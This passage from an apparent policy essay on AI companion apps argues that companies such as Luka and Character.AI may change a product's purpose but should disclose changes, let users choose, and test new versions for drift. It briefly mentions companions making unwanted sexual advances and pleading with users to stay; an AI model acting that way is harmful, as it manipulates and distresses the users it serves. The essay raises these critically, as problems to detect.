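There is a good case against requiring companies to keep to a product's stated purpose at all. Users often discover a better use for a product than its maker had in mind. ChatGPT began as a demonstration. If Luka had kept to its launch plan, Replika would still be a copy of its owner, and many people who valued it as a friend would never have had that friendship. A strict rule would give a founder's first press release more weight than the wishes of millions of adults. Kay says most people who choose AI companionship know what they are getting into, and it would be condescending to assume she is wrong about herself.

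Such a rule would also be easy to evade. Almost any change would fit Character.AI's description of itself as an entertainment platform. Companies with honest, specific aims would face the most restrictions, so their lawyers would soon advise them to describe their products as entertainment too.

These are strong reasons not to freeze a product's purpose, but they do not justify changing it without telling anyone. When users want a change, a company loses little by announcing it and asking them first. Existing users could accept it, keep the old version for a stated period, or leave with their conversations and a refund for the unused part of their subscription. Some Replika users wanted romance, and others complained about sexual advances they had refused. Letting each user choose would have served both groups better than making the same change for everyone.

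Consent has limits here. Someone who will lose a companion by refusing the new terms is not choosing very freely, and few people read the terms anyway. Children cannot consent for themselves to a romantic companion. Consent is also impossible when nobody has noticed a change, a problem a company could partly address by running a fixed set of test conversations on every new version and publishing how the replies differ. If flirtation or pleas to stay clearly increased, the company would notify users, whether or not it had intended the change. OpenAI's published test suite shows that the method is practical for short conversations, but detecting changes in a relationship would require much longer ones.
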